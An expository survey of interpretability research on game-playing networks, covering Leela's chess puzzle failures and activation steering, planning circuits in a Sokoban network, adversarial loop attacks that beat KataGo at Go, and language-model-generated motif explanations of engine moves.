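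### A preference for safe moves

Forgotten solutions tend to look dangerous. In the filtered set, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe play strongly enough to override the correct move.

They measured each layer's preferences with concepts from Stockfish 8, the source that McGrath and colleagues used for their probes. If c(s) is the score for a concept such as king safety in position s, and s_m is the position after move m, then a layer's preference for the concept is

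Δc = Σ_m π(m)·[c(s_m) − c(s)],

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to the move. This is the average change in the concept if the layer chooses the move. In 10,000 positions from games between computers, the early and middle layers leaned towards attack. Later layers cared more about protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this preference causes the failures, the researchers found the direction in the activations that most increases the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations at layer 13 in the opposite direction, by half their average length. With this change, which they call steering, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen the direction and strength on other puzzles, so the result doesn't come from tuning the method to the forgotten ones.

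Steering raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% on an ordinary set of 10,000, with 519 newly solved and 129 newly failed. Pushing in random directions helped much less. These results are good evidence that a preference for safety causes many of the failures. But steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than bring back solutions the network had already found. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, checks or captures, so a general push towards risky moves will find some of them.

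The researchers checked whether steering works simply because it favours such moves. Concepts that better distinguish these moves from others did tend to steer better, but steering with the concept of the opponent's threats worked better than this relationship predicts. Even so, 71.7% is probably an overestimate of how often the preference for safety had suppressed a solution that the network had computed by looking ahead.

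The same preference may lie behind the missed checkmate that Lin and colleagues traced to an uninvolved pawn.

### What steering might cost in ordinary games

With steering, the network failed about 1.5% (129) of the puzzles it had solved without it. The researchers tested this only on puzzles, and the failure rate is a poor guide to how steering affects ordinary play, where most sacrifices simply lose a piece. A match between the steered network and the original, starting from normal openings, would measure that effect directly.

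The ratings by layer suggest that steering could weaken the network's play considerably. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the final layer's attention heads, and the second half of the layer then displaces it. Yet the final layer as a whole adds about 600 Elo points. In 23.3% of the puzzles that the network solves, layer 13 ranks a wrong move first and the final layer corrects it. Because the final layer does more than add caution, these figures don't measure how much steering would weaken play, but they do show that removing the layer would be a bad repair.

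Leela's policy learns to imitate the results of search. To check whether search also prefers the safer move, the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training data on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search effort went to the correct move. Training on these positions would have taught the network to play that move, but they most likely never came up. The researchers think the network learned a preference for safety that is sensible in its training games and applied it to rare positions where it is wrong.

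Search also corrects most of these failures. When the complete program can examine only eight positions, it finds the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles. With 128 positions it finds 92.0%, and with 2,048 it finds 99.1%. Search works here because the value output gives the player a 76% chance of winning on average after the correct move, compared with 22% before it.

### Predicting which solutions the network will forget

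Finding an algorithm inside a network does not show that the algorithm determines its output. Leela fails all 8,648 forgotten puzzles, although a researcher who knew only about its look-ahead would expect it to solve them. Forgotten puzzles also occur in several other Leela networks, but the researchers ran the look-ahead tests and steering experiments on only one.

Knowing about the network's preference for safety makes it easier to predict which puzzles it will forget. In the ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. The steering results imply that the network forgot about 450 puzzles in this set, roughly two-fifths of its failures. Among puzzles that at least one layer solved, the network therefore forgets about 10% of those with a sacrifice and 3% of those without.

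A sacrifice roughly triples the risk of a wrong move, but the network still plays the correct move in nine out of ten of these puzzles. To predict which ones it will miss, researchers would need to know how strongly the late layers favour safety in a particular position and how strongly look-ahead supports the correct move. The researchers have not worked out how the network implements this preference for safety, so for now they can predict only the type of position where it is likely to fail.

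## Why can a Sokoban network solve puzzles larger than those it trained on?

Sokoban is a puzzle game whose levels can be any size, so researchers can use it to test whether a network's look-ahead works on larger boards. They can't do this with chess, because its board is always the same size. In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid of walls and floor and has to push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. A single wrong push can therefore make a level unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves.

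### A network that repeats its layers

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on computer-generated levels with four boxes on a 10×10 grid. It learned from rewards, with no search program and no built-in model of the rules. It has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Let i_t be the encoded board at move t, s_t the network's activations after that move's computation, and f one pass through the three layers. Then

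s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).

The network carries its activations over from one move to the next, so it can continue a computation over many moves. It solved 99% of levels held out from training, while the next best design, a large network that doesn't carry activations over, solved 96%. Guez and colleagues also found that the network could solve levels with more than four boxes.

They also found that the network solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move. During these "thinking steps" it receives the same board repeatedly, and the moves it chooses have no effect. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network, with 1.29 million weights, on 900,000 levels. The table gives its results on levels that were not in its training data.

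| Levels | Solved (%) | Solved with six thinking steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Medium | 76.6 | 81.3 |
| Hard | 42.8 | 49.7 |

The medium and hard sets consist of levels that earlier networks had failed to solve. Extra time helps the network, which suggests that it works towards a solution in stages, but these results don't show what it computes.

### Reading a plan square by square

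In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues used linear probes to look for a plan inside another copy of the network. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never, and the researchers took the correct ones from what the player did in the rest of the game.

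Each probe used only one layer's 32 activations for the square being probed. These probes did far better than probes on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the raw-board probes a lot but hardly improved the activation probes, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time. In some levels, two routes first led to the same target, and then one switched to a different target. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, the probes' predictions kept improving over the 15 extra passes through its layers.

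Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses these routes by building levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added a direction pointing along that route. In the third layer, this made the player take the long route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Adding random directions of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The activations the probes read therefore influence the network's moves over a whole level.

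The researchers also looked at five levels with five or six boxes, and the network again formed routes between boxes and targets. It did so even in levels with no player on the board, though some of these plans later disappeared. These selected examples show that the planning process still runs in unfamiliar levels, but without solve rates we can't tell how often it succeeds.

### A plan that takes time to form

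Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar probe could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also noticed that the player sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, which is odd because every move carries a small penalty.

The researchers think the loops give the network time to complete its plan before it makes a push it can't undo. Most loops began within the first five moves, and giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the player then followed the same path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller this penalty, the more the network stood still instead of walking in loops.

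The probe's predictions also improved faster during loops, by 0.96 percentage points per step compared with 0.60 at other times. But the predictions were worse when a loop began (an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68%), so they had more room to improve. The replacement experiments are stronger evidence because they show that the network can do without most of the walking if it gets the same amount of computation.

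### Where the network stores its paths

A probe can locate a plan without showing how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the weights of the same trained network. The network's activations form 96 grids the same size as the board, called channels, with 32 in each layer. The researchers found that many channels can be interpreted without a probe. For example, a "box down" channel is strongly active on the squares from which the player will push a box down.

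| Type of channel | Number |
|---|---|
| Box movement in one direction | 20 |
| Player movement in one direction | 10 |
| Movement in several directions | 29 |
| The player's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The first three types, 59 channels in total, hold the plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had stored from earlier computation, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

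Some channels represent moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others represent later ones. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The second box's move stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, and then the short-term channel for the second box's direction becomes active.

### How a path grows

The network updates its channels by convolution. For each square, it takes a weighted sum of the activations on that square and its eight neighbours. The contribution to channel k at square (x, y) is

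Σ_c Σ_{a,b} W_k,c,a,b · h_c(x + a, y + b),

where h_c is the activation in channel c, and a and b each take the values −1, 0 and 1. The weights W, called a kernel, are the same for every square. Each layer combines several such sums with information from the picture of the board.

Taufeeque and colleagues identified the following steps:

1. Kernels that read the picture activate the path channels near boxes, targets and the player.
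2. Extension kernels lengthen each path by one square at a time. From a box they work forward, so "down" on one square activates "down" on the square below. From a target they work backward, activating the square above.
3. Weaker kernels add turns, for example by activating "right" on a square that a box would reach by moving down. Because they are weaker, a path usually continues straight unless something blocks it.
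4. Walls, targets and boxes add negative values that stop a path from running through them.
5. If a path reaches a dead end, the extension kernels carry the negative value back along it. This weakens the path and allows another one to take over.
6. If several short-term channels are active on one square, each suppresses the others until the strongest remains.

The researchers tested the fifth step on 512 levels. They looked for squares where part of a plan had suddenly weakened after the value at a neighbouring square became negative, then made that value positive. This prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. They point out that negative values in short-term channels also have other uses, such as suppressing rival directions.

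### A small grid by hand

In the following grid, the box on square 1 has to reach the target on square 9, and square 5 is a wall. The player can use the open floor around the grid to get behind the box, but the example includes only box paths that stay within the nine squares.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (box) | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 (wall) | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 (target) |

The box can go down through squares 4 and 7 and then right through 8, or right through 2 and 3 and then down through 6. In a simplified version of the network with one channel for each direction, the plan develops as follows.

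| Stage | "Down" is active on | "Right" is active on |
|---|---|---|
| After reading the board | 1, 6 | 1, 8 |
| After one extension | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 7, 8 |

At first, the channels contain the two possible pushes from the box's square and the two pushes that would put a box on the target. One extension adds squares 4 and 2 by working forward from the box, and squares 7 and 3 by working backward from the target, which completes both routes. The turning kernels would also activate "right" on square 4, but the wall on square 5 cancels this.

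"Down" and "right" still compete on square 1. Suppose both values start at 1. At each update, "down" becomes 1.6 times its old value minus the old value of "right", and "right" becomes 1.5 times its old value minus the old value of "down". These numbers are made up, but in the real network "down" also reinforces itself more strongly than "right" does, which breaks ties.

| Update | "Down" on square 1 | "Right" on square 1 |
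|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.59 | −0.24 |

"Down" wins, and the extension kernels can carry the negative value for "right" along squares 2, 3 and 6 to erase that route. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this competition in a real level with two equally good routes. When they set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

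This account helps resolve a disagreement about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues conclude that it evaluates its plans, because it replaces routes that don't work. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it gives each complete plan a value and picks the best, though they had low confidence in this conclusion. The kernels can reject a bad route without valuing complete plans, because obstacles weaken paths locally and directions compete one square at a time.

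### Why the same weights work on a larger board

The network applies the same kernels to every square, whether the level is 10×10 or 20×20. If "down" on one square activates "down" on the next, it can do so anywhere on the board. A longer path needs more repetitions of this step, and the network can continue them over several moves because its activations carry over from one move to the next.

This works because a Sokoban move changes only neighbouring squares, whereas the winner in Nim depends on all the piles at once.

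The final part of the network, which turns the activations into a move, is not local. It has separate weights for each square and accepts only a 10×10 board. To test larger levels, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this part with probes that read the next move at every square, then combined the probes' results. The new output agreed with the original on only 77.9% of moves in medium levels, so some failures on larger levels may come from the replacement rather than the network's plan.

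The network also computes the average and maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds both back into its layers. One fully active square raises the average by 1/100 on a 10×10 board but only 1/1,600 on a 40×40 board. The layers therefore receive somewhat different signals on large boards even if the local situation is the same.

### How well it does on larger levels

With the new output, the network solved some much larger levels from an online collection without further training.

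| Size of level | Solved | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side longer than 10 squares | 221 of 486 | 45 |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19 |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13 |

The largest levels the network solved have 378 squares, almost four times as many as its training levels. The levels differ in difficulty as well as size, and many are hard for people too. Among levels with both sides longer than 10, the network without thinking steps solved about half in three of the easier sets and almost none in the other sets. Difficulty therefore seems to matter at least as much as size.

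Zigzag levels are a better test of how the network handles size because they are easy to understand and can have any length. The player must move boxes through a series of vertical lanes to targets on the other side. The network solved these levels up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. If it handled larger puzzles only by repeating a local operation, enough extra steps should have let it solve the larger levels too.

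In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found the likely reason the network struggles with much larger levels. Activations in its path channels weaken as a path gets longer, and in a 40×40 level they faded after 10 to 15 squares. Training had made the kernels only as strong as 10×10 levels required.

For example, if each one-square extension multiplies the activation by 0.8, a starting value of 1 falls to 0.8^15 ≈ 0.04 after 15 squares. If the weights are 1.2 times as large, the factor becomes 0.96, and the activation is 0.54 after 15 squares and 0.20 after 40. If they are 1.4 times as large, the factor is 1.12 and the activation grows with distance, so negative values from obstacles may be too weak to cancel a bad path.

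The real network behaved in much the same way. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that maintain and update the plan by 1.2, it solved zigzag levels up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 version of a level with a dead end, which the original network could solve at 20×20 but not at 30×30. On even larger levels, the activations faded again. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and could no longer backtrack. (The main text of the paper credits the factor of 1.4 with solving a 40×40 level, but the detailed results show the success at 1.2.)

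### Which failures the mechanism predicts

The repair is strong evidence for this explanation because the researchers used the explanation to choose which weights to change, and scaling other groups worked less well. But they already knew that the network failed on large zigzag levels, and they didn't calculate from the weights that it would fail at 16×16 and not at 14×14 or 20×20. The mechanism does imply that failures should depend on the distance a path has to cover, not on the area of the board, so a large level in which every box is close to its target should cause little trouble.

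The mechanism also led to the more surprising prediction that the network should choose whichever route connects first, even if it is longer. Because paths grow one square at a time, the first to connect is usually but not always the shortest. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares. When they edited the starting activations so that both routes were two squares from completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. This is only one level, but the network's solve rate alone would have given no reason to expect either result.

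A preference for whatever connects first could also explain some failures on boards of the normal size. The network solves some levels only when given six thinking steps. Without them, it pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which can block the other boxes. More thinking steps don't always help, though. The network solved one level with up to 16 but failed it with 32 or more.

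Other failures don't follow from the known mechanism. In one level, the network keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, although Bush and colleagues saw it resolve such conflicts elsewhere. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can change its plan for no apparent reason. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain what determines when it switches from one box to another. Four more networks trained from different random starting weights developed the same kinds of path channels and extension kernels, so the main mechanism isn't unique to one network. The researchers didn't check whether the failures recur in those networks.

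Researchers could use the fading of long paths to predict which large, unseen levels the network will fail to solve. They could run the network on each level, inspect its path channels before the first push, and predict failure if the path from a box fades before it meets one from a target. If the network fails even though the paths connect, the cause must be something else, such as the replacement output or a plan that blocks a later box.

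## Why do superhuman Go programs misjudge some positions?

KataGo was the strongest Go program with public code when researchers began attacking it in 2022, and with search it plays far better than any human. It can still lose to a tactic that an amateur would stop. Researchers know which positions cause the failure, and people can set them up without a computer's help, but nobody has established why KataGo misjudges them.

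### Groups, liberties and loops

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it even with perfect play. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent can't fill the last point of one eye while the other is open, because a stone placed there would have no liberties. A group without two eyes can still survive by connecting to a living group or by capturing some of the stones around it. Otherwise it is dead, even if the opponent needs many more moves to capture it.

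A cyclic group of stones forms a closed loop, usually around some of the opponent's stones, whereas most groups have ends, like a branching line. In the diagram, X is a black stone, O is a white stone and a dot is an empty point.

```
Closed loop      Broken loop

X X X X X        O X X X X
X O O . X        X O O . X
X O O . X        X O O . X
X . . . X        X . . . X
X X X X X        X X X X X
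```

On the right, a white stone in one corner separates the two ends of the black group, but the white stones inside still can't get out. The rules of Go give a closed loop no special protection. If White surrounds either group from outside, that group's only liberties are the five empty points inside.

### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the attacker, only to beat KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The training worked as follows:

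1. The attacker started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. It learned only from its own moves, so it didn't learn to imitate KataGo.
3. In its search, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. It played an early, weak version of KataGo first. Once it won often enough, the researchers switched to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game, while KataGo was behind under the computer rules. When the researchers added a rule against early passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it won by capturing loops of stones. The new attacker also beat KataGo without the passing rule (see table).

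| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 41 of 50 |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 |

The attacker is a poor player in general. It lost to an amateur on the research team and reached only novice level on a public Go server.

In a typical game, the attacker gives up most of the board and places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group with a loop, and the attacker slowly surrounds the loop. For most of the game, KataGo's value network usually predicts with more than 99% confidence that KataGo will win, and this confidence often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the loop. On boards smaller than 12×12, the attacker did not produce loops or win.

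Even KataGo's wins don't show that it judges loops correctly. Wang and colleagues examined ten of them, and in each the attacker had built a loop or something close to it. In four games the attacker missed a chance to capture it. In the other six KataGo broke out, but mostly with moves that also made sense as routine play.

### A human attacker

Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than its new opponents', and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

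Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on the KGS Go server at the time. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the same tactic against several programs.

Pelrine could create new positions that KataGo would play badly, knowing little more than that it overrates closed loops. An explanation of generalisation should make such predictions possible, but this rule about loops only describes where KataGo fails and doesn't explain why.

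### Too little search?

Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker. An expert found the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won, and the researchers had KataGo search longer from there. With the original search of 1,600 positions, KataGo ranked a losing move first in all ten games. It found a winning move in five games when it searched 50,000 positions, and in eight when it searched 500,000.

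More search helps KataGo, but the attacker can partly compensate by setting longer traps. After the attacker trained against KataGo with more search, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, up from 6.4. The researchers also tested KataGo on five positions from games in which it had searched a million positions per move. It chose a losing move in all five, even when it searched a billion.

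The root cause is an error in the value network, not too little search, because the search relies on that network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates a loop as safe until just before the capture, the search has to look almost that far ahead to find the danger. More search makes KataGo less likely to lose the game because of the error, but it doesn't correct the network.

### Too few examples?

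From December 2022, KataGo's creator, David Wu, started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with cyclic groups. He included similar groups with different numbers of liberties, so the network could learn which differences matter. By May 2023, the original attacker won 5.9% of its games against the network alone.

Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it again won nearly half its games against KataGo with search. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack on later versions of KataGo. They also tried a stronger defence, in which KataGo and the attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table gives the win rate of a loop-building attacker trained for each network.

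| KataGo network | Attacker's wins at 4,096 positions per move (%) | Attacker's wins with more search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 97 | 82 (1 million positions) |
| May 2023 | 47 | 17.5 (100,000) |
| December 2023 | 65 | 27 (65,536) |
| May 2024 | 75 | 56 (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | 59 | 42 (65,536) |

The attackers had different amounts and types of training, and Wang and colleagues stopped training theirs early to meet a conference deadline. The rise from 47% to 75% therefore doesn't show that KataGo's defence got worse.

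In the nine-round experiment, KataGo learned to beat nearly every attacker it had trained against, but new attackers kept finding loops that it misjudged. They did this by varying the loop's size, its location and the stones inside it, changes that make little difference to a human defender. The training also made KataGo weaker against its original network, which beat the final one in 66% of games at a search of 4,096 positions per move.

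Wu offered an explanation in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study by the research organisation FAR.AI. Loops can differ in size, eyes, the number of liberties each group has and much else, so the number of combinations is enormous. Self-play covers ordinary fights between groups well, but too little of what the network learns from them carries over to loops.

These results show that the network didn't learn a general rule for loops from the examples. Training corrected its mistakes in the situations that the examples covered. A lack of examples could still be the cause, because even after Wu added more, they made up only a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's games.

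It is unclear how well current versions do. The KataGo project introduced a larger network design in May 2024 and has since added support for transformers. There seem to be no published attacks of this kind on its networks from 2025 or 2026.

### A flaw of convolutional networks?

KataGo's network, like the Sokoban network, relies on convolutions, which update each point from its immediate neighbours. Wu suggested that the network judges a group by passing information along its stones, and that in a loop it can't detect when the information has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same liberties again. The loop in the diagram has five liberties, but going round it twice would give a count of ten and make the group look much safer than it is.

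In the online discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu supported this idea with matched positions. KataGo consistently misjudged closed loops but didn't make this error when the surrounding group didn't link back to itself. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside the loop. The error therefore requires a closed loop, not just an enclosed group.

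KataGo's input includes liberty counts computed by ordinary code, which should prevent the simplest version of this mistake. But a loop of stones can be impossible to save even when it has several liberties, so the network itself has to determine whether the group can make eyes or escape.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolutions cause these misjudgments by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a design in which any two points on the board can exchange information directly. The program learned through self-play and reached roughly the level of top human players when it searched 32,768 positions per move. The original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer searched 512 positions per move. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games when the transformer searched 65,536 positions per move.

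The failure therefore doesn't require convolutions. The attacker is itself a small convolutional network and regularly captures loops, which is further evidence that convolutions don't always prevent a network from handling them. But the transformer was trained with only about a fortieth of the computation used for KataGo's June 2022 network, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. They also cite a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network that was less vulnerable to loops than a convolutional network, but still vulnerable.

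The transformer result also doesn't rule out part of Wu's idea. A transformer's design doesn't require it to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, but it could still learn a way of counting liberties that goes wrong on loops.

### What self-play leaves out

The programs known to misjudge loops all learned through AlphaZero-style self-play, though for the few that are closed-source this is only probable. Tseng and colleagues therefore consider self-play a likely remaining cause. Loops are rare in self-play, and both players use the same network. If the network rates a loop as safe, neither player has much reason to attack or defend it. The loop may then survive, and the game's result will seem to confirm the rating.

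The idea that self-play causes this weakness remains a conjecture. Tseng and colleagues reached it by elimination, and they say the weakness could instead come from deep learning in general. Rarity alone doesn't explain why KataGo misjudges loops in particular, so there may be a second cause, such as the faulty count that Wu proposed. Researchers could test the role of self-play by training two identical networks, one against itself and one against a varied group of opponents, and comparing how they judge the same loops.

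A network can also miss a rare exception, such as one created by Go's "superko" rule, which forbids a move that would repeat an earlier board position. One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. The attacker got the network to give away two stones that superko then stopped it from recapturing properly.

Wu changed the superko setting in the network's input for these positions and found that its outputs stayed the same, although the setting decided the outcome. This showed that the network was ignoring the setting. He thinks it overgeneralised from ordinary games, where the same arrangement of stones is usually harmless.

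### What changes inside KataGo when a loop closes

To find where KataGo misjudges loops, Wang and colleagues made three pairs of positions. The positions in each pair differed only in the colour or location of one or two stones, so that the loop was complete in one and incomplete in the other. The change barely affected the game, and the best moves stayed the same. Yet in two of the pairs, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

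The researchers then compared the network's activations, which have 256 channels per layer. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The difference was fainter in the pair where the loop was safe. As a control, they used a fourth pair in which the loop was broken in both positions, and those channels no longer stood out.

They also compared KataGo before and after Wu added loops to its training. On a position with a loop, the largest changes in layer 26 were in the same channels. The newer version's activations differed little from the older version's in the early layers, and the difference became clear only from about layer 21.

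These comparisons show that some activations depend on whether the loop is closed and that training on loops changes them, but not that those activations cause the error. The channels might detect the loop itself, or they might reflect the network's mistaken conclusion that the group is safe. If they detect the loop, that would count against the claim by Tseng and colleagues that Go programs fail to represent loops at all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the error may not start in these channels.

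Activation patching would be a stronger test. Researchers could copy the suspected channels from the position with a broken loop into the position with a closed one. If the value network then rated the doomed group correctly, the error would have to pass through those channels. They could also check whether earlier layers evaluate the loop correctly before later layers replace that evaluation with a wrong one, as happens with some chess puzzles.

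### Could anyone have predicted the failure?

Go programs are also weak at handling ladders, which researchers might have predicted from the limits of the network. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture stones that the other is trying to save, and each has only one useful move at a time. The pattern repeats diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves, until it reaches the edge or other stones. A stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide the result, and a network with a fixed number of layers may not be able to follow the sequence that far.

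Wang and colleagues report that many programs misjudge ladders, sometimes even when they search thousands of positions. KataGo avoids the problem because ordinary code works out the ladders and passes the results to the network. This fix was possible because people already knew about the weakness.

Wu had found years earlier, by trying test positions on several programs, that they misjudged cyclic groups, whose stones form a loop. Wang and colleagues learned this only after training their attacker, and nobody had known that a player could produce such positions reliably enough to win. Both Wu and Wang's team made their discoveries by studying the programs' outputs, not by analyzing their activations.

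A trained attacker can find a weakness that no researcher has thought of, but it tends to settle on the first one that works. It can also fail to find a weakness that exists. In the nine-round experiment, three of the attackers did poorly against the networks they trained against, but the final attacker beat those networks. An attacker's low win rate is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an alternative called MADRID, which uses less computation, needs no training and searches for varied situations in which a program fails.

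Probes and sparse autoencoders would probably have missed the problem, since loops are rare in ordinary games and few researchers would have thought to label them. A better approach would have been to work out how KataGo judges whether a group is safe, and then look for shapes where that method fails. Zhou and Riis did something similar when they used their account of parity to find a chess endgame that Leela's policy misplayed.

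If KataGo does count liberties as Wu suggests, anyone who had found this in its weights could have predicted its trouble with loops without watching it play. But researchers haven't yet worked out how KataGo judges groups, so they still can't predict which loops a defended version will misjudge.

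## Can an explanation be tested on positions it was not built from?

Kellin Pelrine won new games by using the rule that KataGo overrates closed loops, which was a demanding test of the rule. Researchers haven't tested most explanations of game-playing networks this rigorously. They usually study some positions, propose an explanation and support it with the same positions or very similar ones.

An explanation can overfit just as a network can. Suppose a researcher wants a yes-or-no property that holds on four boards and fails on four others. An irrelevant property that is equally likely to hold or fail on each board has a 1 in 256 chance of fitting all eight. A search through 10,000 such properties would find about 39 that fit, and testing these on held-out boards would rule out nearly all of them.

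### Explanations written as small programs

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) built a held-out test for explanations of why Stockfish prefers one move to another. Their explanations consist of motifs, which are short Python programs that take a position and return True or False. One simple motif checks whether the player to move has more material.

They chose 100 positions from master games in which the best move keeps an advantage of about one pawn and an alternative loses it. For each, they used Stockfish to generate three groups of later positions:

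- 12 positives, which follow the best move and keep the advantage.
- 12 negatives, which follow the alternative.
- 8 nearby negatives, which also follow the best move, but in which the player later makes a weaker move and loses the advantage. Each is the same as a good line until the last move by each side.

The researchers kept only quiet positions, with no check or obvious capture pending. They showed a language model four positives and four negatives, and it proposed motifs. They then ran each motif on eight unseen positions from each group. A motif should return True on the positives and False on the rest, and its score is the lowest of the three accuracies.

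Suppose a motif is right on 7 of 8 positives, 8 of 8 negatives and 2 of 8 nearby negatives. Then

score = min(7/8, 8/8, 2/8) = 0.25.

Averaging over all 24 positions would give 0.71 and hide the fact that the motif usually stays True after the advantage has gone. In one example, the motif was "Black has a pawn on d6", which had little to do with who was better. It separated the positives from the negatives but was also True on a nearby negative.

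### Direct prompting against a discovery loop

When Press and Golubev simply asked language models for general chess concepts, the models mostly returned details of the boards in the prompt. One of GPT-5.5's motifs checked for White bishops on c1 and g2. It fitted the examples, but it was also True on every similar position where it should have been False, and it scored zero.

Their alternative, BinProp, builds a collection of motifs before it sees the position to be explained:

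1. The language model proposes a motif.
2. A program runs it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions and subtracts the share of losing positions where it is True from the share of winning ones. For extra material this gives 61.5% − 5.5% = 56 points.
3. The program keeps the motif if the difference exceeds one point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate an existing one. A stronger motif can replace those it overlaps.
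4. The model receives the result, with examples of failures, and tries again, for 100 rounds.

To explain a move, BinProp chooses at most three motifs that fit the eight example boards and have a large difference in step 2. The table gives average scores on held-out positions in chess and draughts (American checkers).

| Language model | Chess: direct (%) | Chess: BinProp (%) | Draughts: direct (%) | Draughts: BinProp (%) |
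|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1 | 29.6 | 35.5 | 24.1 |
| Opus 5 | 4.9 | 29.1 | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5 | 25.4 | 37.1 | 49.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 | 23.3 | 35.9 | 50.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9 | 21.6 | 41.5 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3 | 21.4 | 13.0 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2 | 20.5 | 39.3 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2 | 17.4 | 37.8 | 40.1 |

BinProp improved every model's score in chess, though DeepSeek's gain is small enough to be chance. It also helped all eight models in Go and shogi, and seven of the eight in draughts.

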